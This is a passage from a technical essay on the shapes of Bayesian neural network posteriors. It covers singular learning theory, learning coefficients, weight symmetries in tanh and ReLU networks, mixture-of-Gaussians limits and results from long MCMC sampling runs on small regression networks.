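w₁ = w₂ = (cos t, sin t), with t running from 0 to π

Along this path, the slope is always cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the likelihood is constant. The sum of squared weights is always 2, so the density of a Gaussian prior with equal variances is constant too. The posterior density is therefore the same at every point on the path.

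| Part of the way | Slope on the straight line | Nats below the start | Slope on the rotated path (unit 1 + unit 2) | Nats below the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 281 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 500 | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 281 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 |

(The figures in nats cover only the likelihood.) Halfway along the path, unit 2 supplies the whole slope and unit 1 contributes nothing. Unit 1's weights can then change sign without lowering the likelihood, and unit 1 can supply the slope again with both weights negative. A network with a single hidden unit has no other unit to supply the slope while the signs change.

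Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, describe the set of best weights for any number M of hidden units. Under a Gaussian prior with equal variances and slope 1, the solutions with the highest prior density are w₁ = w₂ = v, where v is any vector of length 1. For M = 1 there are two such vectors, 1 and −1. For M = 2 they form a circle, and for M = 3 a sphere, both of which are connected. (Sampling shows that individual weights in wider versions of this network increasingly resemble their prior.)

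The posterior remains non-Gaussian even when its modes are connected. With two units and n = 100, the mode is a ring along which the log posterior is constant. The curvature matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every point on the ring, so the Laplace approximation does not exist there.

The same counting works for linear networks of any depth and width. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) counts the connected pieces of the set of weights that compute a given matrix. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, including the input and output layers. If the matrix has rank r, the highest rank the network can produce, the set has 2ᵇ pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. If the rank is lower, the set has one piece.

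The one-unit network has b = 1 and therefore two pieces, while the two-unit network has b = 0 and one piece. A chain of four single weights with a positive slope has b = 3 and eight pieces, one for each pattern of signs whose product is positive. Widening one of the three hidden layers leaves four pieces, and widening all three leaves one.

The solutions form separate pieces when a hidden layer has no spare width, because each solution then contains an invertible square matrix whose determinant is either positive or negative. Any continuous path from one sign to the other passes through a matrix that has lost some of the rank the target needs. In the one-unit network, that matrix is the single number a. With spare width, the network can get from one sign to the other by switching off one unit, flipping its sign and switching it on again. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space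 Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of pieces for linear networks from the symmetries of the weights, and shows that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, reduce that number.

Two results extend the pattern to nonlinear networks. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) studies networks whose hidden units square their input, so the output is a quadratic form. With two units, the set of weights that fit x₁² − x₂² has eight disconnected pieces, and adding a third unit connects them. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) applies the determinant argument to a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and no more hidden units than training examples. The set of perfect fits is disconnected if the targets are varied enough to need every hidden unit.

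These results concern exact solutions of small or idealised models. They make it plausible that spare units explain the low-loss curves found between image classifiers, but they do not prove it.

### A true slope of zero

If β = 0, every network with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the set of best weights is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, the valley still curves upwards in one direction and is flat in the other. At the origin, all the second derivatives of K are zero. Along the diagonal a = b, K rises only as the fourth power of the distance from the origin. With n = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the point (0.1, 0.1) is only 0.05 nats worse than the origin.

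The limiting density derived above would now be π(a, 0)/|a|, which cannot be normalised because its integral near a = 0 is infinite. At finite n, the width of the spike in u cuts the integral off, and the probability spreads roughly evenly over the logarithm of |a|. The cut-off moves towards zero as n grows, so a growing share of the probability lies near the crossing. In the limit the posterior shrinks to the origin, but very slowly. For a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, σ² = 0.1 and an estimated slope of zero, the probability that at least one weight is larger than 0.1 in size is 72% after 10,000 observations, 42% after 100 million and 30% after a trillion. In a regular model with the same noise, each weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.003 after 10,000 observations.

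### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes what replaces the Gaussian formulas in such cases. It starts from a volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the near-optimal parameters, those with K less than ε. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient* (unrelated to the λ of weight decay), and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. A smaller λ means near-optimal parameters are more plentiful.

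In a regular model with d parameters, the region K < ε is a small ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The table compares three two-parameter cases. It assumes a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]² and omits the constant 1/(2σ²).

| K | Best parameters | V(0.0001) | V(0.00000001) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | one point | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 | 1 | 1 |
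| (ab − ¼)² | hyperbola | 0.014 | 0.00014 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | crossing axes | 0.056 | 0.0010 | 1/2 | 2 |

Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume 10,000-fold around a single point, 100-fold around the hyperbola and 55-fold around the crossing axes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same crossing-axes example to introduce the theory to mathematicians.

Calculating λ in general requires a change of coordinates. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, for any analytic K (one that equals its power series near every point), there are local coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the prior's volume element is proportional to a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all j and all the local coordinate systems, and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one system that attain this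 minimum.

The three cases show the rule at work:

- For a²b² the original coordinates already have the right form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights. Each gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.
- For the hyperbola, take ab − ¼ and a as the coordinates. Only the first appears in K, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- For a² + b², substitute b = a·s. Then K = a²(1 + s²), the positive factor 1 + s² is harmless, and the change of variables multiplies the volume element by |a|. So k = 1 and h = 1 for a, and λ = 1, which is d/2.

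The normalising constant Z in Bayes' rule connects this volume to the data. Relative to the likelihood at a best parameter, Z is roughly the prior average of exp(−nK). Parameters with K much larger than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those with K below 1/n contribute fully, so Z is about V(1/n) up to a constant factor. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the *free energy* F = −log Z:

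F = n·L₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

Here L₀ is the average training loss, without weight decay, at a best parameter. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which matches the power of n in the Laplace estimate of Z. Dropping the bounded term then gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes that the posterior of a singular model differs from every normal distribution, so BIC does not approximate the free energy in general.

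At n = 10,000, log n is 9.2 and log log n is 2.2. The penalties, in nats, are:

| Model | λ | m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, two weights | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Product, β = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Product, β = 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The last column gives the exact integral for σ² = 0.1, standard Gaussian priors and an estimate equal to the truth. The regular model there is y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with both true weights zero. The bounded term adds roughly 2 nats in each row, which is not small compared with the penalties, but it doesn't grow with n. The BIC penalty would be 9.2 nats for both versions of the product model, because BIC counts the two weights as separate parameters.

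One can also measure λ without algebra by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log n before applying Bayes' rule, averaging nK under this flattened posterior, and dividing by log n. In the product model with β = 1, the posterior variance of the slope becomes σ²(log n)/n, so the average of nK is ½ log n and λ = 1/2. The 2012 paper bases a criterion called WBIC on this average, and researchers use a local version of the method to estimate learning coefficients in trained networks.

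The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of the parameter space, and the posterior can jump from one region to another as data accumulate. Watanabe (2024) calls these jumps phase transitions in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*. Region k has its own lowest expected loss L_k and learning coefficient λ_k, and its posterior probability is roughly proportional to exp(−nL_k − λ_k log n). Suppose a simpler region has λ = 1/2, and a more accurate one has λ = 1 but a loss lower by 0.001 per observation. The simpler region holds most of the posterior until about 4,200 observations, and the more accurate one holds most of it after that. A Gaussian fitted before the switch would then be centred in the wrong region.

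### Assumptions and the limiting shape

Watanabe's theory does not need the theorem's conditions on uniqueness and curvature, but it assumes that the expected loss is an analytic function of the parameters, that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and that the prior is smooth. It also has a condition on the noise, which he calls *relatively finite variance*. Let f be the log-likelihood ratio between a best parameter and θ for one observation, so that K is the average of f. The average of f² must then be at most a constant times K.

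The variance condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular. When the model is both singular and misspecified, the condition fails in general, and the free energy can behave differently. A real image classifier is probably both, since no setting of its weights is likely to reproduce the true distribution of labels exactly. The analyticity assumption is also awkward for networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which has a corner at zero, although Watanabe cites calculated learning coefficients for some deep convolutional ReLU networks.

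Under these assumptions the posterior has a limiting shape, but usually not a Gaussian one. Watanabe measures position by t = nK, the number of nats by which the expected log-likelihood of the whole data set falls short of its best, together with a location on the solution set. In the limit, the density is proportional to

t^(λ−1) · exp(−t + √t · ξ)

multiplied by a fixed distribution over locations that depends on the prior and on the geometry of the singularities. The quantity ξ is random and Gaussian, and it carries the sampling noise in the data. If ξ were zero, t would follow a gamma distribution with mean λ. A typical draw would then be λ nats from the best fit, instead of the d/2 nats of a regular model.

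For the product model, ξ is a single number that only shifts the estimated slope. In richer models, ξ varies across the solution set, so random variation in the sample gives some equally good parameters more posterior weight than others, even as data grow. In a regular model, ξ only moves the centre of the Gaussian to the maximum likelihood estimate.

The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, as in the classical theorem. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Watanabe's results are asymptotic and often require checking technical conditions after a change of coordinates, and it develops a version for finite samples. Deep networks may be far from the asymptotic limit, since, as Watanabe remarks, even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity for such a model.

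## One-hidden-layer tanh networks

In the two-weight network, doubling one weight and halving the other left the function unchanged, so the best weights formed a curve. Suppose the hidden unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Doubling a and halving b in a·tanh(bx) then gives a different function. The continuous freedom disappears, and a finite number of equivalent weight settings remains, provided the network has no neuron to spare. With k hidden neurons and one input, the network is

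f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_k tanh(b_k x + c_k)

and the data are f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each neuron has an outgoing weight a, an incoming weight b and a bias c, so the network has 3k + 1 parameters.

### Counting the copies

Swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged because the order of a sum does not matter. Reversing the signs of a neuron's a, b and c together also leaves it unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The k neurons have k! orders and 2ᵏ patterns of signs, so k! · 2ᵏ parameter settings give the same function.

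For example, take f(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(x + 3) + 2 tanh(−2x + 3). The first neuron can be (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 3) or (−2, −1, −3), the second can be (2, −2, 3) or (−2, 2, −3), and either can come first, so eight parameter settings give the same function.

| Hidden neurons | Copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 10 | 3.7 billion |
| 128 | 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴ |

The last figure comes from *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023). In deeper networks the counts for the layers multiply, so a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each has about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ copies.

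If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight, all copies have the same posterior density. Every neuron in a layer then has the same marginal posterior, as *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) points out. For tanh neurons, the sign reversal also makes the posterior mean of every a, b and c zero. Averaging the weights over the posterior therefore gives a network with a constant output, however well the individual networks fit.

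### When the limit is a mixture of Gaussians

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network has no removable neuron, the only other networks of the same size that compute the same function come from swapping neurons or reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias. Such a network with k neurons has k! · 2ᵏ equivalent copies, including itself. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates the conditions under which a neuron is removable: its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight is zero (it then adds only a constant), or its incoming weight and bias equal those of another neuron, possibly with both signs reversed.

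One can see why by letting x be complex, since the values of f on the real line determine its values at complex x. The function tanh(z) has poles, where it becomes infinite, at z = iπ/2 and at every point that differs from it by a whole multiple of iπ. The poles of a·tanh(bx + c) nearest the real line are therefore at x = −c/b ± iπ/(2b). Their position gives b and c up to a common sign, and their strength, a/b, then gives a. If there are several neurons, the pair of poles nearest the real line among those with the same real part belongs to a single neuron. One can work out that neuron's weights, subtract the neuron from f and repeat until no neurons are left. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that typical weights satisfy.

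The same poles determine when the Fisher information is invertible. For Gaussian noise, the matrix is singular exactly when some nontrivial linear combination of the derivatives of f with respect to the weights is zero at every input. The derivative with respect to a is tanh(bx + c), which has simple poles, and the derivatives with respect to b and c have double poles. These cannot cancel unless a neuron is removable. Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* states the theorem that, if the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, the information matrix is singular if and only if the network has a removable neuron. The full proof is in a 1996 paper. The theorem is for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

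These results are the strongest support for the Bernstein-von Mises theorem in a nonlinear network. Suppose the true function is a k-neuron network with no removable neuron, k stays fixed, the inputs cover the whole real line, and the weights are restricted to a bounded region whose interior contains every copy of the true parameters. Then exactly k! · 2ᵏ parameter settings are optimal, and each has an invertible Fisher information matrix. The theorem's argument applies near each one, so the posterior approaches a mixture of k! · 2ᵏ Gaussians. These Gaussians differ only by swaps of neurons and sign reversals, and they have equal mixture weights if the prior is symmetric under those changes.

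*Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on Rᵈ* (2016) proves a general version of this result for any model in which finitely many parameter values match the data. As data grow, the prior stops affecting the shape of each Gaussian but still affects its mixture weight. If every network weight has a prior mean of 0.5 and variance 1, a copy containing the neuron (2, 1, 3) has about 400 times the posterior probability of the copy containing (−2, −1, −3), however much data arrives. Both copies compute the same function, so the predictions do not change.

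The theorem still fails as stated, because the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian centred at one copy tends to 1 − 1/(k! · 2ᵏ), which is 7/8 for two neurons. The Laplace estimate of the normalising constant at one mode is too small by a factor of k! · 2ᵏ. For ten neurons, this is an error of 22 nats in the log of the constant, enough to reverse a comparison between networks of different widths.

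One copy is enough for predictions, though. Wiese and colleagues prove that, under a prior with the same symmetries, integrating over a region with one copy of each network and multiplying by the number of copies gives the full Bayesian model average. A sampler therefore loses no predictive accuracy by staying in its starting copy. It would rarely leave anyway, because a barrier separates the copies, as one separated the two branches of the hyperbola. For a one-neuron network that computes 2 tanh(x), with 100 inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5 and σ² = 0.1, the barrier is 1,600 nats high.

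*Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance between the mixture and the posterior. The mixture has a Gaussian at each mode, weighted by the height of the peak and the volume that its curvature implies. The bound shrinks like 1/√n. It requires a bounded third derivative near each mode, thin tails, and a curvature matrix at every mode whose eigenvalues stay above a fixed positive number.

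They tested the mixture on the two-neuron network in the example above, with 100 equally spaced inputs and noise of variance 10/n, so increasing n made the measurements more precise but did not change their number. With all seven parameters unknown, the posterior had eight modes, one per copy. With the biases fixed at their true values, only the swap remained possible, so the posterior had two modes.

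Egéa and colleagues then used the mixture for importance sampling, which draws from an approximation and reweights the draws to correct for its errors. The effective sample size, the number of independent posterior draws equivalent to the weighted sample, approached the full 1,000, and the shortfall shrank like 1/n. When they drew from the prior instead, with only two weights unknown, the effective size of 100,000 draws fell towards 1. This is good evidence for the mixture limit, but only in the easy case where the true network uses both of its neurons.

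### One spare neuron

Suppose the true function is 2 tanh(x) and the network has two neurons. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, list the weight settings that reproduce a function needing one fewer neuron. For this example, these settings are the following, along with their swapped and sign-reversed versions.

| How the spare neuron is used | Neuron 1 (a, b, c) | Neuron 2 (a, b, c) | Output bias d | Shape of the set |
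|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is idle | (2, 1, 0) | (0, b, c), any b and c | 0 | plane |
| It adds a constant | (2, 1, 0) | (a, 0, c), any a and c | −a·tanh(c) | surface |
| It shares the work | (a, 1, 0), any a | (2 − a, 1, 0) | 0 | line |

None of these sets shrinks as data arrive. At any realistic sample size, an idle neuron's incoming weight and bias stay spread over a range that the prior determines. The plane and the surface meet at a = b = 0 for neuron 2. Near there, the neuron contributes a constant plus roughly a·b·x/cosh²(c), which is the two-weight product again, with a true slope of zero. The learning coefficient is 5/2, compared with 7/2 for a regular model with seven parameters.

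The spare neuron also removes the barrier between copies, as the second hidden unit did in the linear network. Suppose neuron 1 is (2, 1, 0) and neuron 2 is (0, 0, 0). The following steps replace neuron 1 by its sign-reversed copy in the other position:

1. Change neuron 2 to (0, −1, 0). Its outgoing weight is zero, so the function does not change.
2. Lower neuron 1's outgoing weight from 2 to 0 while lowering neuron 2's from 0 to −2. The two contributions always add up to 2 tanh(x).
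3. Change neuron 1 to (0, 0, 0).

The likelihood is constant along the path. With a standard Gaussian prior, the log posterior density never drops more than half a nat below its starting value, whereas without the spare neuron it drops by 1,600 nats. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a network has at least one removable neuron, paths made of straight segments connect all the weight settings that compute its function, including the copies. If at least half the neurons are unnecessary, seven segments are enough to connect any two of these settings.

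A neuron that contributes very little to the true function has much the same effect at moderate sample sizes, just as a slope of 0.05 looked like zero in the two-weight network. The mixture of Gaussians then appears only with much more data.

Fukumizu proposed deleting neurons during training whenever their effect on the output fell below a threshold proportional to 1/n, which keeps the information matrix invertible. This fits the size of the network to the data, whereas deep learning usually uses networks larger than the data require.

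One can defend the theorem by arguing that no real function is exactly a small tanh network, so every extra neuron improves the fit a little and the best weights usually have no removable neuron. Fukumizu and Amari consider this a plausible assumption in practice. The mixture limit might therefore be common for a fixed network with endless data. However, the sample must be large enough to detect the effect of the least useful neuron. Sussmann's theorem also covers only weights that compute the same function, so two different functions could still fit equally well.

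### ReLU networks

The ReLU activation restores the continuous freedom in every neuron that contributes to the output. For any s > 0,

a·max(0, bx + c) = (a/s)·max(0, s·bx + s·c)

(Wiese and colleagues allow any nonzero s, but the identity fails when s is negative.) A ReLU network with k active neurons and no spare ones therefore has at least a k-dimensional set of equivalent weights, and its Fisher information matrix has at least k zero eigenvalues. Neither adding data nor removing neurons solves this problem unless one also fixes the scale of each neuron, for example by requiring its incoming weights to have length 1.

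Fixing the scale changes the model unless one adjusts the prior to match. Wiese and colleagues exclude ReLU from their theorem but suggest that one representative of each network is enough there too. One representative is not enough with a Gaussian prior. For example, the function a·max(0, bx) with b > 0 depends only on the slope ab. With standard Gaussian priors on a and b, the prior favors slope 1 over slope 3 by a factor of 55 among networks with b = 1, but by a factor of 12 after integrating over all pairs with the same product. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* accordingly writes the posterior as an integral over all rescalings of a sum over all swaps.

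A ReLU neuron can also output zero on every training input, and then all its weights keep their prior distribution. With inputs between −5 and 5, this happens whenever c < −5|b|, which has a probability of about 6% under a standard Gaussian prior on b and c. Sommer and colleagues note that these regions of parameter space do not affect training but should still have positive posterior probability.

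### Modes that compute different functions

Fitting a Gaussian at one of several copies of a mode does not harm predictions, because the copies all compute the same function. If other modes compute different functions, though, the Gaussian leaves out predictions that the posterior supports.

Fukumizu and Amari proved that the training loss can have local minima that are not global. Their construction starts from the best network with one neuron fewer and splits one of its neurons into two, whose outgoing weights sum to the original weight. Varying how the weight is divided gives a line of points in the larger network where the gradient of the loss is zero. Under a condition on the curvature, part of that line consists of local minima, although the larger network can usually fit better elsewhere. Without weight decay, these minima form a line segment instead of an isolated point, so even a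 local Gaussian approximation to the posterior fails there.

Wiese and colleagues looked for different functions in sampled posteriors. They trained a network with three tanh neurons on synthetic regression data, ran many independent sampling chains, and undid the sign reversals and swaps of neurons in the draws. One mode remained on one dataset and three on another, where plots of the outputs showed three different curves. A Laplace approximation at one of those three modes would have missed the other two.

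To decide how many chains to run, they assumed three modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. They used a general bound to conclude that 1,274 chains would find all three with 99% probability. The bound is very loose, since a direct calculation gives 56. But the share of chains that end in a mode need not equal its posterior probability, so running many chains can find all the modes and still weight them incorrectly.

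Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured the weights as well. They used a noisy version of exclusive-or, with points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. The four corners had 30, 100, 10 and 80 points, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 around each. They chose uneven numbers so that any remaining symmetry would come from the network and not from the data. The network had two hidden neurons with logistic activations and nine parameters, each with a uniform prior between −5 and 5.

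They used nested sampling, an algorithm that estimates how much of the posterior each mode holds, and counted a mode if its share was at least a thousandth of the largest mode's share. The full posterior had 14 modes, and two were left when they restricted the input weights to exclude copies. Two functions with eight copies each would make 16 modes. The difference may come from the edge of the prior, since reversing the sign of a logistic neuron also shifts the output bias and can push a copy outside the allowed range.

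The two remaining modes corresponded to different classifiers. The first contained the best fit to the training data, but the second did better on new data drawn in the same way. The average over both, weighted by their posterior shares, performed between the two on the new data.

The restriction on the weights excludes some functions altogether. Neurons with input weights (1, 4) and (0, 1), for example, have no copy that satisfies it. The true number of distinct modes could therefore be higher than two, but Yallup and colleagues saw no visible change in the combined predictions when they imposed the restriction. The experiment is very small and shows only that distinct modes can occur with 220 data points.

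Copies of a mode remain however large n becomes, because their likelihoods are equal at every sample size. Modes that represent different functions usually have different expected losses, so the worse one loses posterior probability as n grows. If the peaks are equally wide and the mean losses differ by 0.01, the worse mode has roughly a tenth of the other's probability after 220 observations and practically none after 2,000. Yallup and colleagues concede that a much larger training set would resolve much of the problem in their example.

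Two functions can both keep posterior probability as the number of data points n grows only if the gap between their mean losses shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Egéa and colleagues illustrate this with the one-dimensional loss (x² − 1)² + (x + 1)²/n. Its minima are at −1 and near 1, and in the limit they hold 98.2% and 1.8% of the probability. If the second term shrinks only like 1/√n, all the probability concentrates at −1. So for a fixed network, a posterior split between distinct functions is mostly a problem of limited data.

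## Small regression networks sampled at length

The posterior of a regression network with a few hundred weights is too complicated to work out by hand, but the network is small enough for an algorithm to draw weight settings from it. The usual algorithms build a *chain*, in which each new setting is a modification of the last. If a chain can reach every part of the posterior, the distribution of its draws eventually matches the posterior. Sommer and colleagues ran such chains on six standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, with between 308 and 45,730 examples. Most of their networks had no more than seven layers and 64 hidden units.

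They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle moving over the log-posterior surface. They mostly used a variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, which sets the length of each trajectory automatically. They ran up to 12 chains per network and kept 8,000 draws from each (4,000 for the two largest datasets), usually after 10,000 warm-up steps.

### Modes that merge layer by layer

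To compare layers, they sampled a network with six hidden layers of eight tanh neurons under a standard Gaussian prior, and plotted pairs of weights with a different color for each chain. In the first layer, the chains sat in separate tight clusters, as expected if each chain stays near one of the symmetric copies. Deeper in the network the clusters widened and merged, and in the output layer they narrowed again. The variance within each chain followed the same pattern, and the weights of the middle layers contributed most to the main directions in which each chain moved.

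Sommer and colleagues conjecture that the inputs and outputs tightly constrain the neurons in the first and last layers. Neurons in the middle layers can take many values and swap roles as long as the network's output is still correct.

The measured spread in the middle layers may be too small, because a chain that still has a trend hasn't finished exploring the posterior. One measure of movement was the slope of a straight line fitted to each chain's path, and the slopes were steepest in the deeper layers.

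The pattern also undermines *R-hat*, the standard check on whether chains agree. R-hat compares the variance between chains with the variance within them, and values near 1 suggest agreement. If first-layer chains sit at 2 and −2 with a spread of 0.1 each, R-hat is about 20. If the means of middle-layer chains have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each chain has a spread of 1, it is about 1.04. Averaging R-hat over all the weights can therefore make the network appear to have converged when its first layer has not. Sommer and colleagues instead cut each chain into four pieces and compare these. This detects a chain that is still drifting but can miss one that is stuck in one of several modes.

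### Chains that never get going

Many chains didn't reach a good region. The table gives the share of chains under a standard Gaussian prior that had lower test error than a linear model.

| Hidden units | Airfoil, ReLU | Airfoil, tanh | Concrete, ReLU | Concrete, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 64 | 36% | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| 3 layers of 32 | 0% | 67% | 0% | 38% |

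When a chain fails, its first proposals typically land where the posterior density is practically zero, so the sampler rejects them and cuts its step size. The steps soon become so small that the chain stays near its starting point. Sommer and colleagues tried five other priors, including Gaussian and Laplace priors with scales from 0.1 to 10, and the shares hardly changed. The starting point therefore seems to matter more than the prior.

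With ReLU, a bad start can leave neurons that output zero on every input, so the likelihood has zero gradient with respect to their weights. This can't be the main cause of the failures in wide networks. Kobialka and colleagues calculate that with one positive input and M hidden units, the probability that every unit is off is 2⁻ᴹ, so this problem should disappear with width, whereas the failures in the table increase. Sommer and colleagues also point to the scale of the weights. If it doesn't change with layer width, the outputs of networks with unbounded activations can explode.

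To remedy this, they trained 12 networks in the ordinary way and started one chain at each. With ReLU networks of two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 100 warm-up steps were then enough. They scored predictions by the average log density at the true test values, in nats, so higher is better. Averaging the 12 trained networks without sampling scored 0.19 on the airfoil data, and 1,000 draws from each chain raised this to 0.58. On the protein data the score rose from −1.05 to −0.75. The gain was larger in networks with nine hidden layers of eight neurons, whose score on the energy data rose from 0.80 to 2.11.

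They conclude that no warm-started model did worse than the linear one, but in their own results one did on the concrete data. With 100 draws per chain, its average error was 0.70, against 0.63 for the linear model, and the error varied widely between repetitions. With 1,000 draws, the average error was 0.31.

Starting the chains at trained networks solves the practical problem but can bias the pooled samples. Each chain explores the neighborhood that the optimiser found, and pooling the chains gives every neighborhood equal weight, even though their posterior probabilities may differ.

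### Ten million draws

Kobialka and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Sommer's, used the warm start on a much larger scale. They ran 10,000 chains on the airfoil data, each for a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons (more than 900 weights and biases), and kept 1,000 draws from each chain. For comparison, they drew eight million samples for a small network with one hidden layer on the same data.

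In the small network, plots of two weights at a time showed sharply separate shapes that reflected the symmetries. In the large network, pairs of middle-layer weights formed a single smooth cloud centered near zero, much like the prior, while pairs from the first and last layers still had multiple or narrow peaks. The authors take the absence of gaps as a sign of "a smooth connected surface".

That inference is weaker than it looks from the plots. Reordering neurons moves a pair of weights to many positions, and the number depends on the layer. With 16 neurons per layer, two first-layer weights into the same neuron have 16 possible positions, one for each place that neuron could take in its layer. In a middle layer, the two neurons that the weights come from can also be reordered, which gives 16 × 16 × 15 = 3,840 positions. Two weights into one output have 16 × 15 = 240. With 10,000 chains,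 thousands of isolated clusters could look like one cloud in the middle-layer plots and still be separate in the full weight space. The spread within single chains, which Sommer and colleagues measured, is better evidence that the modes themselves are wide.

### Balanced weights

A Gaussian prior favors balanced weights in a ReLU neuron, as in the two-weight product model. Among the weight settings that compute the same function, the prior density is highest where the length of the incoming weight vector equals the absolute value of the outgoing weight.

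For the whole posterior, Kobialka and colleagues prove a theorem about layers in ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the loss has zero slope along that change. It follows that the inner product between a layer's weights and their loss gradient is the same for every layer. Integration by parts gives the posterior average of the same product when the gradient includes the prior, and it equals d_l, the number of weights in layer l. Removing the prior's contribution leaves

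E‖W_l‖²/τ² − d_l = B, with the same B for every layer

where τ² is the prior variance. The mean squared weight in layer l is therefore τ²(1 + B/d_l).

The paper doesn't mention it, but the formula implies that the layers with the most weights stay closest to the prior. A network with five inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 80, 256 and 16 weights in its layers. If B were 20, their mean squared weights would be 1.25τ², 1.08τ² and 2.25τ². This may partly explain why middle layers look most like the prior. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the networks in the sampling experiments, because they had biases and Sommer's used tanh.

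Under mild regularity conditions, the result is exact at every sample size and needs no approximation to the posterior. But it fixes only averages, so it does not determine the posterior's shape.

### Work shared among duplicate neurons

A wider network can also split a ReLU neuron into copies. Suppose a small network has a neuron with incoming weights of length 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. A wider network can use two copies whose incoming weights point in the same direction, one with length 1 and outgoing weight 1, the other with √3 for both. Their contributions add up to 1 × 1 + √3 × √3 = 4, the same as 2 × 2, and the sum of squared weights is 8 in both networks, so the posterior density is the same too. In general, copy m has √ρ_m times the original neuron's weights, and the shares ρ_m add up to one.

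The *Dirichlet distribution* is a standard distribution for such shares. When all its parameters equal α, lopsided splits are more likely if α is below 1, and nearly equal splits are more likely if α is large. With two copies, the multipliers √ρ₁ and √ρ₂ trace out a quarter circle. Spreading probability evenly along this arc gives the shares a Dirichlet distribution with α = ½, so most splits are lopsided.

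Kobialka and colleagues then account for the space around the arc. With p inputs, a neuron's weights can turn in p directions, and they argue that the room in each direction grows with the neuron's length. This multiplies the density by ρ_m to the power p/2 for each copy, which raises α to (p + 1)/2. With five inputs, α is 3, and if there are two copies, each one's share is between 15% and 85% with 95% probability. Kobialka and colleagues say in their conference slides that more inputs concentrate the split around equal shares. The standard deviation of a share falls from 0.19 with five inputs to 0.13 with 13.

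Rügamer tested this law on data from a known network with five inputs and five hidden units. He sampled networks with up to 40 hidden units on 64 to 16,384 observations, and assigned each sampled neuron to the true neuron with the most similar direction. The shares followed the predicted distribution closely for groups of 2 to 14 copies.

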